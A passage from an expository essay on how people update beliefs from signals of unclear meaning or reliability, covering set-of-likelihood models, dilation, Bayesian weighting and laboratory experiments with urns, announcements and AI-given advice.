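In the opposite case, the bettor knows that the payoff urn is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly black, but she doesn't know N, the number of balls that went into the signal urn. N is either 0 or 45, and she hasn't been told the odds. She sees a red ball.

If N is 0, the signal urn is a copy of the payoff urn. The chance of drawing a red ball from it is 0.9 if the payoff urn is mostly red and 0.1 if it is mostly black. Since both cases were equally likely beforehand, after drawing a red ball she thinks the payoff urn is mostly red with probability 0.9, and her chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82.

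If N is 45, the signal urn has 100 balls, of which 54 are red if the payoff urn is mostly red and 46 are red if it isn't. The same ball now raises the probability that the payoff urn is mostly red to only 0.54, so her chance of winning is 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.46 × 0.1, or 0.532.

She has seen the ball clearly and has no doubt about her prior, but she lacks a single likelihood function, so the same red ball could be either strong evidence or hardly any. A set of priors does not capture this part of the organisational idea.

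Epstein and Halevy look for how this kind of doubt would show in a person's choices, using a property that every user of Bayes' rule obeys. Under this martingale property, the belief before a signal equals the average of the possible beliefs after it, weighted by how likely each signal is. If a person expected the signal to raise her estimate on average, she would already have reason to raise it. In the urn, red and black signals are equally likely whatever N is, so the two possible later beliefs get equal weight.

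A cautious bettor violates the property because she assumes the worst case for her bet on red. She treats the signal as weak after a red ball and uses 0.532, but treats it as strong after a black ball and uses 0.18.

| How she reads the signal | Chance of red after a red ball | Chance of red after a black ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| N is 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| N is 45 | 0.532 | 0.468 | 0.5 |
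| Equal weight on both | 0.676 | 0.324 | 0.5 |
| Whichever is worse for a bet on red | 0.532 | 0.18 | 0.356 |

Her two beliefs average 0.356, although she started at 0.5. Neither possible value of N would produce such a drop on its own; it comes from switching between them. Unequal weights cannot restore the average for both colours. A weight of ten-elevenths on the red signal brings the bet on red back to 0.5, but with the same weight her bet on black averages only 0.21. By symmetry, she values a bet on black at 0.18 after a red ball, so her valuations of the two colours add up to 0.712. This is Ellsberg's pattern again, but it appears only after the signal arrives.

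Someone who knows that a confusing signal is coming may value the bet less even before it arrives, so Epstein and Halevy take the first valuation before the bettor has heard of any signal. In their experiment, people violated the property more often when N was unknown, though by no means always in the cautious direction.

The property also distinguishes the two kinds of model. Suppose N is 5 and she knows it, but she thinks the chance that the payoff urn is mostly red lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Her worst-case chance of winning is 0.34 at the start, 0.5 after a red ball and about 0.22 after a black one. The last two average 0.36, slightly above the first. Epstein and Halevy show that, given the symmetry of their urn, caution about only the prior raises the average, while caution about only the likelihood lowers it.

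### Good news and bad news

The same switching appears with ordinary forecasts, not just with urns. In *Ambiguity, Information Quality and Asset Pricing* (2004; final version 2008), Epstein and Schneider treat a signal as the truth plus noise. The amount of noise lies within a known range, but nobody can narrow it down further. The noisier a forecast is, the less weight it deserves.

A baker expects to sell 100 loaves tomorrow, then sees a forecast that she thinks deserves a weight between 0.2 and 0.8. If she is cautious, a forecast of 120 loaves raises her estimate by a fifth of the gap, to 104, while a forecast of 80 lowers it by four-fifths, to 84. She treats bad news as more reliable than good news, even when both come from the same forecaster.

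A single figure for reliability would not distinguish where the range lies from how wide it is. In Epstein and Schneider's example, a stock suddenly becomes popular with journalists. The maximum reliability of a day's news stays about the same, but the minimum falls because so much of the new coverage is padding. When a foreign stock lists in New York and more analysts begin to follow it, the maximum rises while the minimum stays the same. The range widens in both cases, but the news becomes worse only in the first.

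In Epstein and Schneider's model, investors pay less for a stock as soon as they learn that hard-to-read news about it is coming, because they expect to discount the stock when the news arrives. Epstein and Schneider apply the model to September 2001, when the American stock market fell on reopening on the 17th, fell further over the following week and then gradually recovered. They argue that the continued fall is hard to explain if investors knew how reliable the news was. If investors thought the news was accurate, a run of bad news long enough to cause the fall would have been very unlikely, and if they thought it was inaccurate, they would have largely ignored it. A much less extreme run would explain the fall if investors were unsure how reliable the news was and treated each piece of bad news as reliable. The calibration shows that doubt about the news could have produced this pattern,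 but doesn't establish that it did.

### Incomplete, contradictory and unstable signals

A set of likelihoods can represent an incomplete signal almost directly, with one likelihood function for each way of filling the gap. Writing in April 2020, Epstein and Halevy used the death rate from COVID-19 as their example. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 confirmed cases and 50 deaths, the virus kills one in twenty if only those 1,000 people caught it, but one in two hundred if another 9,000 had it mildly and never took a test. Another month of the same counts would not show how many infected people went untested, but a survey that tested people at random would.

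Contradictory signals raise the separate question of what to do with two answers that disagree. Smithson (2013), in *Conflict and Ambiguity*, sets out two common rules for combining experts' estimates when each expert gives a range. One rule averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The other uses the outer envelope, which runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. He then builds separate measures of imprecision within each estimate, which he calls ambiguity, and conflict between estimates. The table applies both rules and his variance-based measures to three pairs of estimates.

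| The two estimates | Average | Outer envelope | Imprecision | Conflict between midpoints | Conflict between endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6, and 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 7, and 3 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 1 to 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 to 4, and 4 to 8 | 2 to 6 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging gives the same answer in every row, so someone who sees only the pooled figure cannot tell whether the two experts' estimates agree or barely overlap. The envelope keeps the disagreement, but estimates of 2 to 6 and 3 to 5 give an envelope of 2 to 6, the same as if both experts had said 2 to 6. The two measures of conflict give different results for the middle row, where both experts centre on 4 but one is much more certain than the other. Whether that counts as a disagreement depends partly on how people see it, and none of the models Smithson tested matched people's judgments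 throughout.

A model by the economists Gajdos and Vergnaud, which Smithson adapts, makes the choice of rule a matter of degree. One weight sets how far to move the experts' matching endpoints towards each other, and a second sets how far to shrink each expert's range. If the ranges stay at full width, moving the endpoints all the way together gives the average, and leaving them in place gives the envelope. Moving them halfway turns the estimates of 0 to 4 and 4 to 8 into 1 to 5 and 3 to 7, with an envelope of 1 to 7.

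How to combine two experts' conflicting signals depends on why the experts disagree. If both measured the same thing with some random error, averaging makes sense because the errors partly cancel. If one is right and the other has made a mistake, averaging can be absurd. A passenger who hears from one guard that the train leaves from platform 2 and from another that it leaves from platform 8 should not wait on platform 5. Choosing a rule for combining signals therefore means assuming an explanation for the disagreement, and a person who averages out of habit assumes random error without noticing.

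Epstein and Schneider's 2007 paper illustrates unstable signals with two urns of five balls each. In both, a coin toss decided whether one ball, the "coin ball", is black or white. The other four include at least one black and one white, and nobody knows the colours of the remaining two. In the first urn, all five balls stay the same. In the second, a new administrator replaces the four other balls before every draw without knowing what earlier administrators did, and the only rule is to include at least one ball of each colour.

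Before anyone draws a ball, the two urns look identical. A patient observer will learn the proportion of black balls in the fixed urn. There are two things to learn about the changing urn, and she can hope to learn only the colour of the coin ball. That ball is in the urn for every draw, so its colour gradually becomes clear. But even when she is sure that it is black, the next draw will come from an urn with two, three or four black balls out of five, so her range for the chance of drawing black stays at 0.4 to 0.8 however long she plays. The bakery's complaint cards work in the same way. After several years the owner may be quite sure that the bread is good and still have no idea how many of next month's cards will come from people who want a voucher.

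More data can make the observer less certain for a while. In the model, she keeps only the accounts of past draws that fit them well enough. If she drops any account less than a tenth as likely as the best one, then after five draws with three black balls she puts the probability that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. If she drops only those less than a thousandth as likely, her range widens between the fifth draw and the twentieth, because a longer record allows more accounts of what the administrators were doing. The range narrows again later.

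This gives a precise version of the test from the first section, which was whether more data of the same kind would settle the matter. It also shows how much the answer depends on the observer's earlier decision that the administrators follow no pattern worth looking for. If each administrator secretly copied the mix from two draws earlier, a suspicious observer could detect this and correct for it, as with the drifting kitchen scale. Epstein and Schneider admit that their model takes the split between what can and cannot be learned as given, though they point out that the Bayesian model does too.

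### Dilation

In the urn with unknown N, the hint left the bettor with a range instead of a single number, but a red ball was still evidence for red. In worse cases, even the direction of the evidence is unclear.

A fair coin lands behind a screen, and a child looks at it and calls out "heads" or "tails". The child may be telling the truth or playing a game in which everything means its opposite. The listener knows only that the call is right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Before the call, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. If the child says "heads", the probability of heads equals the rate at which the child tells the truth, which is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the child says "tails", it equals one minus that rate, which has the same range. The listener therefore knows before the call that either word will make her much less sure of the probability of heads.

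Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect in 1993 and called it dilation. Whatever the signal turns out to be, the new range contains the old one and is wider. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that dilation conflicts with the well-known Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a final decision.

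The conflict costs the listener money. Suppose she holds a bet that pays $100 on heads, and can swap it for $40 at any time. Before the call, the bet is worth $50 to her, so she keeps it. After the call, a maxmin listener uses the worst-case chance of heads, 0.1, so she values the bet at $10 and takes the $40. She does this whether the child said "heads" or "tails". If she foresaw this, she would pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the call.

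She could instead resolve in advance to ignore the child. This plan would look worth $50 when she made it, but she would want to abandon it as soon as she heard the call. Epstein and Schneider avoid such reversals by building consistency over time into their model. As a result, their investors mark a stock down before the confusing news arrives, so the information still does harm, but earlier.

Dilation is less common than this example might suggest. It requires that the listener cannot rule out a link, in either direction, between the signal and the coin. If she knew that the child could not see the coin and was only guessing, the call would be right half the time, and her belief would stay at 0.5. Some of the more alarming examples in the philosophical literature tacitly drop this requirement. Where it does hold, the wide range accurately describes what the call could mean, but giving up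 $10 because of it is harder to defend.

### Giving the readings probabilities

A Bayesian listener assigns probabilities to how honest the child is. If she has no more reason to expect truth than lies, those probabilities balance around 0.5, so the call leaves her belief in heads at 0.5 and she keeps her bet. The same method works on the urn. If a bettor gives N a 50 per cent chance of being 0, her probability of red after a red ball is the average of 0.82 and 0.532, or 0.676. She again has a single likelihood function, made by averaging two, and Epstein and Halevy confirm that she then obeys the averaging property whatever weights she chooses. On this view, ambiguity about what a signal means is ordinary uncertainty about one more variable.

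The urn example does not show one advantage of the method. A red ball reveals nothing about N, because red comes up half the time in either case, but many signals carry information about how they should be read. One is the milk van's log, which showed entries of 38 and 39 with no unit. A Fahrenheit instrument would produce such a log for nine in ten fresh loads and one in ten spoiled ones. A Celsius instrument would produce it for half of the spoiled loads and, through some fault, for one fresh load in a hundred. Assuming that 19 loads in 20 arrive fresh, the probability that this milk is fresh is 0.99 if the unit is Fahrenheit and 0.28 if it is Celsius.

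Someone who keeps both readings without weighting them can conclude only that the probability that the milk is fresh lies between 0.28 and 0.99. But most vans work, so this log is about 25 times as likely with a Fahrenheit instrument as with a Celsius one. A Bayesian who already knew this about vans, and thought the two units equally likely before seeing the log, now gives Fahrenheit a probability of 0.96 and concludes that the milk is fresh with a probability of 0.97.

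People who work with sets of likelihoods can use that knowledge too, by dropping readings that fit the signal badly. The result depends heavily on how many they drop. A rule that keeps only the best-fitting reading leaves just Fahrenheit and gives a probability of 0.99, while a rule that keeps every reading leads a cautious dairy to pour away good milk. Epstein and Schneider's cut-off lies between the two. Setting it at a tenth removes the Celsius reading, while setting it at a hundredth keeps it.

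Weights also let the bettor calculate how much it is worth to learn which reading is right. Suppose that after the red ball she can swap her bet for a ticket with a known 0.6 chance of winning the same $100. If she gives the two values of N equal weight, her bet has a 0.676 chance of winning, so she keeps it. If she could look up N first, she would keep the bet when N is 0 and swap when it is 45, which would raise her average chance of winning to 0.71. Looking up N is therefore worth about $3.40. The maxmin bettor swaps without looking it up, because her bet's worst-case chance of winning is 0.532. If she did look, the worst case would be that N is 45, and she would swap anyway, so by her rule the information is worth nothing. This is an odd result for a theory of unclear signals, but it does not hold in every case. In the example of the child behind the screen, she would gain a lot from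 knowing whether to believe the call.

If someone can list a signal's possible readings and has some basis for weighting them, a Bayesian model can represent the ambiguity without a separate category for it, and ignoring those weights can lead to worse decisions.

### Where the weights come from

Epstein and Schneider reply that investors often have no basis for assigning a probability to a signal's reliability. In their account, investors can study decades of dividends to estimate how well dividends predict returns, but nobody has a comparable record for a news report about a new kind of event. An investor asked for the probability that such a report is reliable can always give a number, but may be giving one only because someone asked.

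They also describe choices that no weights could explain. Two urns each contain a coin ball, whose color, black or white, was decided by a fair coin toss, and some other balls, half black and half white. The first urn has four other balls. The second has either two or six, and nobody knows which. Someone then draws one ball from each urn, and both are black. The probability that the coin ball is black is now 0.6 in the first urn. In the second, it is 0.67 if there are two other balls and 0.57 if there are six.

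Epstein and Schneider find it natural to prefer the first urn whether the bet is that the coin ball is black or that it is white. But preferring it for black makes sense only if the bettor puts the chance that there are two other balls below 30 per cent, and preferring it for white only if she puts that chance above 30 per cent. This was a thought experiment, and a Bayesian may answer, as with Ellsberg's urns, that someone with both preferences has made a mistake. The example proves that a set of likelihoods can describe choices that weights cannot, but not that anyone ought to make those choices.

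Their other argument is for modesty, because a Bayesian modeller has to pick a prior and a likelihood function, and no axiom determines which ones. The only defence of a particular pair is that a person in that position could plausibly hold it, which Epstein and Schneider find hard to believe outside simple settings. This is a fair objection to Bayesian descriptions of how people think, but it has less force against Bayesian advice, because a decision-maker often doesn't need exact weights. The choice between the bet on red and the 60 per cent ticket depends only on whether the chance that N is 0 exceeds about 24 per cent. The lack of a basis for exact weights matters here only to someone who can't say whether it does.

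### Readings that are not on the list

Both sides have so far assumed that the right reading is on the list. Suppose the person preparing the signal urn had misunderstood the instructions and added 45 red balls and no black ones. Most signals would then be red whatever the payoff urn held, so a red signal would be weak evidence and a black one much stronger. The chance of winning a bet on red would be 0.532 after a red signal and 0.18 after a black one. The cautious bettor used exactly these numbers, so her bet on red is protected against this mistake even though she never considered it. The Bayesian who put equal weight on 0 and 45 overestimates the chance of winning after either signal.

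But this was luck. If N is 0 and the announcer has mixed up red and black, then after the announcer says "red" the chance of red is 0.18, far below the cautious bettor's worst case. A set of likelihoods is also a list of readings, so caution protects only against the readings on the list and any others that happen to fall inside the same range.

Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg challenged, knew about this limit. He meant his theory for "small worlds", simplified pictures of a decision in which a person has already listed the relevant states and the result of each act in each state. He thought that outside a small world, nobody could plan even a picnic by listing every possibility first. His theory provides rules for being consistent within the picture but no rule for deciding whether the picture has left something out. Daft and Lengel described such an omission as a missing dimension.

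A Bayesian can try to allow for this by reserving some probability, say 10 per cent, for "something I haven't thought of". But when a signal arrives, she needs to know how likely it would be if the unlisted explanation were true, and she cannot know that about an explanation she has not formulated. When the bakery's takings recovered in March, the owner could judge how well the recovery fitted her price cut, but not how well it fitted "something else". Epstein and Schneider come close to this point when they describe influences that a person does not understand "well enough even to theorize about", but they still place limits on the effects of those influences.

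Economists have built models of unawareness for people in this position, in which the list of possibilities can grow. Under one rule, a new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. If the owner had given her price cut 75 per cent of the credit and ordinary luck 25, those shares would fall to 45 and 15 once she learned about the diverted buses and gave them 40. The price cut would still be three times as likely as luck. The rule keeps her consistent, but she has to judge the 40 per cent herself, and she can apply the rule only after somebody has told her about the buses.

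## Experiments on signals of unknown or changing reliability

A Bayesian and a maxmin bettor would put different values on the same bet after seeing the same red ball, so an experiment can show which of them people resemble. Many people depart from Bayes' rule even when they know exactly how reliable a signal is, so experimenters need a comparison group with a noisy signal of known reliability to measure how much ambiguity adds to that departure.

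### Valuing a bet before and after a signal

In March 2018, Epstein and Halevy ran such a comparison at the University of Toronto, using the payoff urn and signal urn described above. Each of the 154 participants picked a colour and could win $20 if a ball of that colour came out of the payoff urn. The 68 participants in the control group knew that the signal urn held five extra balls of each colour. The other 86 knew only that it held either no extra balls or 45 of each colour.

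To value the bet, participants compared it with a draw from a basket of 100 numbered balls. Someone who prefers her bet to winning on balls 1 to 44, but would switch if ball 45 also won, values the bet as about a 44.5 per cent chance of winning. Each participant gave three valuations: one before hearing about the signal urn, one in case the signal matched her colour, and one in case it did not. For a Bayesian, the first equals the average of the other two. Epstein and Halevy counted participants as approximately Bayesian if their first valuation was within 2.5 percentage points of that average.

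Their main results cover 129 people. They left out those who switched back and forth within a list of choices and those who valued the bet more after an unfavourable signal than after a favourable one.

| Average valuation after the signal, compared with before | Known reliability (60 people) | Unknown reliability (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower (aversion) | 20.0% | 31.9% |
| About the same (approximately Bayesian) | 50.0% | 31.9% |
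| Higher (liking) | 30.0% | 36.2% |

The share of approximate Bayesians was 18 percentage points lower in the group with the ambiguous signal. The groups were small, so the rough 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1 point to 35. Two-thirds of the extra departures from Bayesian updating were towards ambiguity aversion, but even with the ambiguous signal, slightly more people leaned towards liking ambiguity than towards disliking it. The maxmin model, which assumes a cautious bettor, therefore describes the typical participant poorly.

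The size of the gap depends on which participants are excluded. Among all 154 participants, the share of approximate Bayesians fell from 47 to 31 per cent. In a 2020 draft, Epstein and Halevy reported a larger fall, from 63.6 to 39.6 per cent, after excluding people who made what they considered basic errors. One of these was valuing the bet less after each of the two signals than before any signal, but a person who strongly dislikes ambiguous signals would do the same. They later called this criterion misguided and dropped it.

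Most people in the ambiguous group also reacted weakly to the signal. Someone who thought the two versions of the signal urn equally likely would value the bet at 0.676 after a matching ball and 0.324 after a ball of the other colour. After a matching ball, only one person's valuation was close to 0.676, and three-quarters of the others were below it. After the other colour, three people's valuations were close to 0.324, and 64 of the remaining 66 were above it. A maxmin bettor who fully assumed the worst case would have valued the bet at 0.18 after the other colour, so at most two of the 69 people could have done that. A Bayesian who thought the version with 45 extra balls more likely would also react weakly to both colours, so Epstein and Halevy rely on the average of the two valuations.

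It is harder to say whether the extra departures came from doubt about meaning or from the extra arithmetic. The payoff urn already involved two stages, a coin flip to fill it and then a draw, and only 62 of the 129 people valued it at about one half. With the ambiguous signal, 16 of the 32 people who valued it that way were approximately Bayesian, against 6 of the other 37. The control group showed a similar difference, 21 of 30 against 9 of 30. People who have trouble with chances in stages, or dislike them, may do worse when the signal urn adds another stage. A third group, told that the two signal urns were equally likely, would have helped to separate the explanations. Epstein and Halevy did not run one, but they cite several studies in which many people treated multi-stage risks and Ellsberg ambiguity alike.

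### Sources that may be good or bad

Suppose a weather forecaster is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or 50 per cent of the time. For a single forecast, a Bayesian treats him as a forecaster who is right 70 per cent of the time. Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, tested this in the laboratory by comparing sources of uncertain accuracy with sources of a known, medium accuracy. People reacted less to the uncertain sources, especially when the news was good.

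Liang explains the pattern with two tendencies. People are insensitive to uncertain accuracy, which weakens their reaction to any news. They are also averse to it, so they lean towards whichever accuracy makes the news worse. Both tendencies weaken the reaction to good news, but aversion strengthens the reaction to bad news and so partly offsets the insensitivity.

The Toronto results do not fit this well, because ambiguity there affected responses to bad news more than responses to good news. After an unfavourable signal, those in the control group who missed the Bayesian figure were almost equally split between too high and too low, while nearly all of those in the ambiguous group were too high. After a favourable signal, the share who were too low rose only from 63 per cent in the control group to 75 per cent in the ambiguous group. The two experiments used different signals and different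 ways of valuing bets, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Liang also found the pattern in stock prices, which respond less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no track record, again especially when the forecast is good. This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but investors may have other reasons to discount forecasts from new analysts. For example, they may think new analysts are worse on average, and a Bayesian who thought so would also discount their forecasts.

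### Messages that may be true or false

In the last section's example of dilation, a child behind a screen called out "heads" or "tails", and the listener did not know whether to believe it. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, built a laboratory version. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour and announced a colour. The colour of a chip drawn from a bag determined whether the announcement was true or reversed. The bag held 100 chips of two colours in unknown proportions. Participants then chose a ball colour and said how much money a $20 bet on it was worth to them. They also valued the same kind of bet without an announcement.

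The analysis covers 89 Princeton undergraduates. Shishkin and Ortoleva sorted them by comparing how much money they would accept in place of a bet on a half-and-half urn and in place of a bet on an urn of unknown mix. Of these students, 35 were averse to Ellsberg ambiguity, 37 were neutral and 17 liked it. Under the usual rules for updating a set of priors, all 35 ambiguity-averse students should have valued the bet less after the announcement, whichever colour the computer named.

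Most of the ambiguity-averse participants did not lower their value for the bet when it came with an announcement. Of this group, 57 per cent gave exactly the same value as before, 31 per cent a lower one and 11 per cent a higher one. Of the 17 participants who liked ambiguity, ten (59 per cent) raised their value, as the models predict, and the median rise for the group was $1. However, this group is small, and Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that they used the same answer, the value of the half-and-half bet without an announcement, both to classify people and to measure the change. Anyone who gave too low a figure there by accident would look like a lover of ambiguity and would also seem to raise her value later. Too high a figure would make someone look averse and seem to lower her value later, so this kind of error cannot explain why most averse participants did not lower theirs.

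Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) reported the same main pattern when they published the study.

The experiment also tested whether participants would rather not hear the announcement. They chose between no announcement and an announcement combined with a prize up to $5 larger or smaller. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants valued the announcement at zero, and 37 per cent would have given up prize money to avoid it. But 43 per cent of the ambiguity-neutral participants, who had no ambiguity to fear, would have done the same, so this is not clear support for dilation. Perhaps people just wanted to avoid a complicated question.

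One explanation is that people may settle on a plan before the announcement and stick to it, even though a maxmin listener would want to abandon the plan after hearing the announcement. Another is that they decide not to process a message that could only make them worse off. Shishkin and Ortoleva doubt that participants ignored messages altogether, because many reacted when the payoff urn also had an unknown mix. Among ambiguity-averse participants in that condition, 34 per cent valued the bet more after the announcement and 17 per cent valued it less.

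A simpler possibility is that people thought the announcement was as likely to be false as true, and so learned nothing from it. This Bayesian explanation fits the results for the half-and-half urn perfectly. It is less convincing for the 35 averse people, who valued a bet on an unknown urn at a median of $2.50 less than a bet on a known one. They would have to dislike an unknown mix of balls but treat an unknown mix of chips as 50–50.

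Another experiment points the other way. According to *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022), Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) told people that a dilating signal would arrive, then had them choose between two similar options. The signal mattered only to the second option, which paid slightly more in every state. People preferred the first option, and they also preferred to avoid the signal when they could. Perhaps people will accept a lower payoff to avoid a confusing message when they are choosing between options, but do not lower their valuation of a bet when they consider it by itself. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory that doubt can grow with more information. Epstein and Halevy cite Giustinelli and Pavoni (2017), who studied foreign-born students in Italy and found that they became less sure about the general school curricula as they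 received more information about the system.

### Hedging a guess

Shishkin and Ortoleva's announcement was useless to anyone who had no idea whether to trust it, but Kellner and colleagues studied messages that are partly clear. A computer picked a number between 0 and 100 and sent participants one of three symbols. Participants then guessed the number, and earned more the closer their guess was. One symbol meant that the number was below 50. The other two, a cross and a hash, meant that it was 50 or above. Each of these two also stood for one side of a second boundary, but the colour of a ball drawn from a hidden urn decided which side. Some participants knew the mix of colours in the urn and others did not.

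Suppose the boundary is 96, one of the four values in the experiment, and a cross appears. The number is either between 50 and 96 or between 96 and 100. Someone who thinks both colours equally likely should guess 75, the middle of the whole range, which misses by about 12 on average if the cross means the lower part but by 23 if it means the upper part. A guess of 84 misses by about 14 on average either way, so a cautious person might choose it to protect against having misread the symbol. This is called hedging.

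Kellner and colleagues focused on participants who had updated correctly when the symbols had a fixed meaning. Ambiguous symbols shifted these participants' guesses in the predicted direction. Among those averse to Ellsberg ambiguity, hedging accounted for a significant part of the shift, but anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a judgment, had an effect of similar size. Participants who were neutral towards ambiguity did not appear to hedge, but anchoring affected them too. Attributing the total shift to ambiguity aversion would therefore have overstated its effect by a factor of about two.

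This seems to contradict Shishkin and Ortoleva, whose ambiguity-averse participants mostly did not react. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore an ambiguous message only if it has no value to them in advance. Their own symbols always showed whether the number was above or below 50, so ignoring them meant losing useful information. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after both sets of results were known. A proper test would vary the value of the message's clear part within one experiment.

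### Advice with no stated accuracy

In all these experiments, people knew what the possible readings were. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, withheld most of that information. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the signal.) In each of 160 rounds, 377 people in the United States looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the chance that the person was over 21. They then received a signal from an AI assistant, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. About half of the participants learned how the assistant had been trained and how often it was right. The rest learned nothing about its accuracy.

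On average, people moved seven percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a confident opinion, less when they had been undecided, and hardly at all when it confirmed what they already thought. After an "over 21" recommendation, people who had already put the chance above about 62 per cent did not move on average.

Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. If the advice is right 70 per cent of the time, an undecided person's confidence in what it says should rise from 50 to 70 per cent, while someone who starts at 5 per cent should move only to 11. Someone who starts at 80 should move to 90, because advice that agrees with them is also evidence.

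Kovach and colleagues found that a different rule, called weighted inertial updating, fitted the average responses better. Under this rule, a person whose opinion already agrees with the message keeps her estimate. "More likely over 21" agrees with any estimate above one half, so someone at 80 per cent does not move. Someone who disagrees moves part of the way to the nearest estimate that would agree. If she goes a third of the way, she moves from 5 to 20 per cent, but only from 45 to about 47. On this account, people treat the message as a claim to accept or reject instead of weighing how strong it is as evidence. Participants varied a good deal, however, and only 47 per cent individually met the test for having a point beyond which they stopped moving.

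The same patterns appeared among people who knew the system's accuracy, so unknown reliability cannot fully explain them. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the Toronto one that people handle ambiguous signals in a special way. Some of the large revisions may also have been corrections of careless first answers. When the assistant's answer differs from theirs, people who put the chance at 5 per cent have more reason to reconsider than people who put it at 50 per cent.

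### Evidence that readers interpret for themselves

An unclear signal can also push people's opinions further apart if they each interpret it according to what they already believe. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs When Evidence Is Open to Interpretation*, proposed a rule for how this happens. A person first uses her current opinion to decide what an unclear piece of evidence probably shows. She then remembers that interpretation instead of the evidence and updates on it as if the evidence had been clear, so her opinion counts twice.

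Suppose two readers put the chance that a policy works at 60 and 40 per cent. Both read three vague reports, each as likely to appear if the policy works as if it doesn't. A Bayesian would not change either estimate. Under the double-updating rule, the first reader counts all three reports as favourable and the second counts all three as unfavourable. If they treat a clear favourable report as doubling the odds that the policy works and a clear unfavourable one as halving them, they end up at 92 and 8 per cent.

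In an online experiment by Fryer and colleagues, people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants' earlier opinions were significantly related to how they interpreted the summaries, and more than half updated in a way that would move readers with opposing views further apart. People have loyalties as well as beliefs on these subjects, so some participants may have been defending a side, which would produce much the same answers. Epstein and Halevy note that this experiment was designed to study polarisation, whereas theirs tested whether doubt about a signal's meaning affects people's choices.

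The double-updating rule predicts more confidence after an unclear signal, but experiments by Liang and by Epstein and Halevy mostly found weak reactions. The difference may depend on whether people know that the signal has more than one possible meaning. In the urn experiments, the instructions tell participants that a red ball could mean two things. A reader who has already decided what a vague paragraph means may not notice that it could mean something else.

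### When the source may have changed

The bakery's complaint cards became hard to interpret because the shop had started giving a voucher for each one. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people notice that kind of change. Participants saw a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and judged whether the experimenter had switched to another urn with a different mix. They knew both mixes and the chance of a switch.

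How much one ball should matter depends on the mix of colours in the urns and the chance of a switch. Suppose the first urn is 60 per cent red and the second 60 per cent blue, with a 2 per cent chance of a switch before the first draw. If the first ball is blue, the chance that a switch has happened rises only to 3 per cent. If the urns are instead 90 per cent red and 90 per cent blue, and the chance of a switch is 20 per cent, a blue ball raises that chance to 69 per cent.

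Massey and Wu found that people paid too much attention to the balls and too little to the system producing them. As a result, they overreacted when the system was stable and the signals noisy, and underreacted when it was unstable and the signals precise. Someone who answered 30 per cent to both questions above would make both mistakes. A shopkeeper with this habit would mistake every bad week of an ordinary year for a new trend, but would be slow to notice that the vouchers had changed what the cards meant.

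Participants in this experiment knew how likely a change was, so their signals were unstable but not ambiguous. Kovach and colleagues describe an experiment by Afrouzi and others (2023) in which participants were not told what process generated a series. They saw 40 past values, forecast the next ones, and gave too much weight to the most recent values.

### How ambiguous the laboratory signals were

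By the test in the first section, a signal is ambiguous if more data of the same kind would not settle how to read it. Several of these signals would fail that test. If Epstein and Halevy had let people keep drawing from the signal urn, putting the ball back each time, a few dozen draws would have shown whether one colour made up nine-tenths of it or about half. A long record of Kellner and colleagues' symbols would also have revealed the mix in the hidden urn, because with the boundary at 96 the symbol for the lower part comes up far more often than the one for the upper part. Participants could not read these signals confidently because they saw so few of them.

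Shishkin and Ortoleva's announcements pass the test. The computer names each colour half the time whether or not the bag makes its announcements accurate, so even a thousand announcements would not help anyone judge whether to believe the next one. This was also the experiment in which most people did not change their valuation. If that result holds more widely, people may cope with a deeply ambiguous signal by ignoring it. They lose nothing by doing so when the signal is worthless, but they could lose a lot if someone had a way to check it.

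The urn experiments are good at showing whether people treat a signal of unknown reliability differently from one with known noise, because the experimenter controls everything else. That control requires telling participants what the signal might mean. Kovach and colleagues note that recent experiments by Aina and Schneider (2025) and by Farina and Herman (2026) also give participants a set of possible accuracies or interpretations. Kovach and colleagues gave their own participants no list of accuracies, but the participants still knew that the answer was either over or under 21.

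The urn experiments didn't require participants to think of a reading that the instructions had left out, as the bakery owner would have had to think of the diverted buses. Participants also worked alone, so the results provide little evidence about Daft and Lengel's advice that managers should talk through equivocal problems. To test something closer to the milk van example, researchers could give a group a log full of 38s and 39s, ask whether the milk is safe, and count how many people ask about the unit.

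## Experiments on conflicting and vague sources

Each participant in the urn experiments had to interpret one source, but people sometimes have two sources that contradict each other. Suppose a patient asks two doctors about the chance that a treatment will work, and one says 25 per cent while the other says 75. Another patient asks two doctors who both say "between 25 and 75 per cent". The first patient faces conflict and the second faces imprecision, which most of the researchers below call "ambiguity". In both cases, the estimates average 50 per cent and range from 25 to 75. If only those figures mattered, people would treat the two cases alike.

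### Choosing between vague and contradictory experts

In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two equally believable sources who contradicted each other, although both pairs gave equivalent information. People also found the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson called the preference conflict aversion and suggested two reasons for it. Disagreement may make people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces people to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can agree with both vague sources and only have to tolerate the uncertainty.

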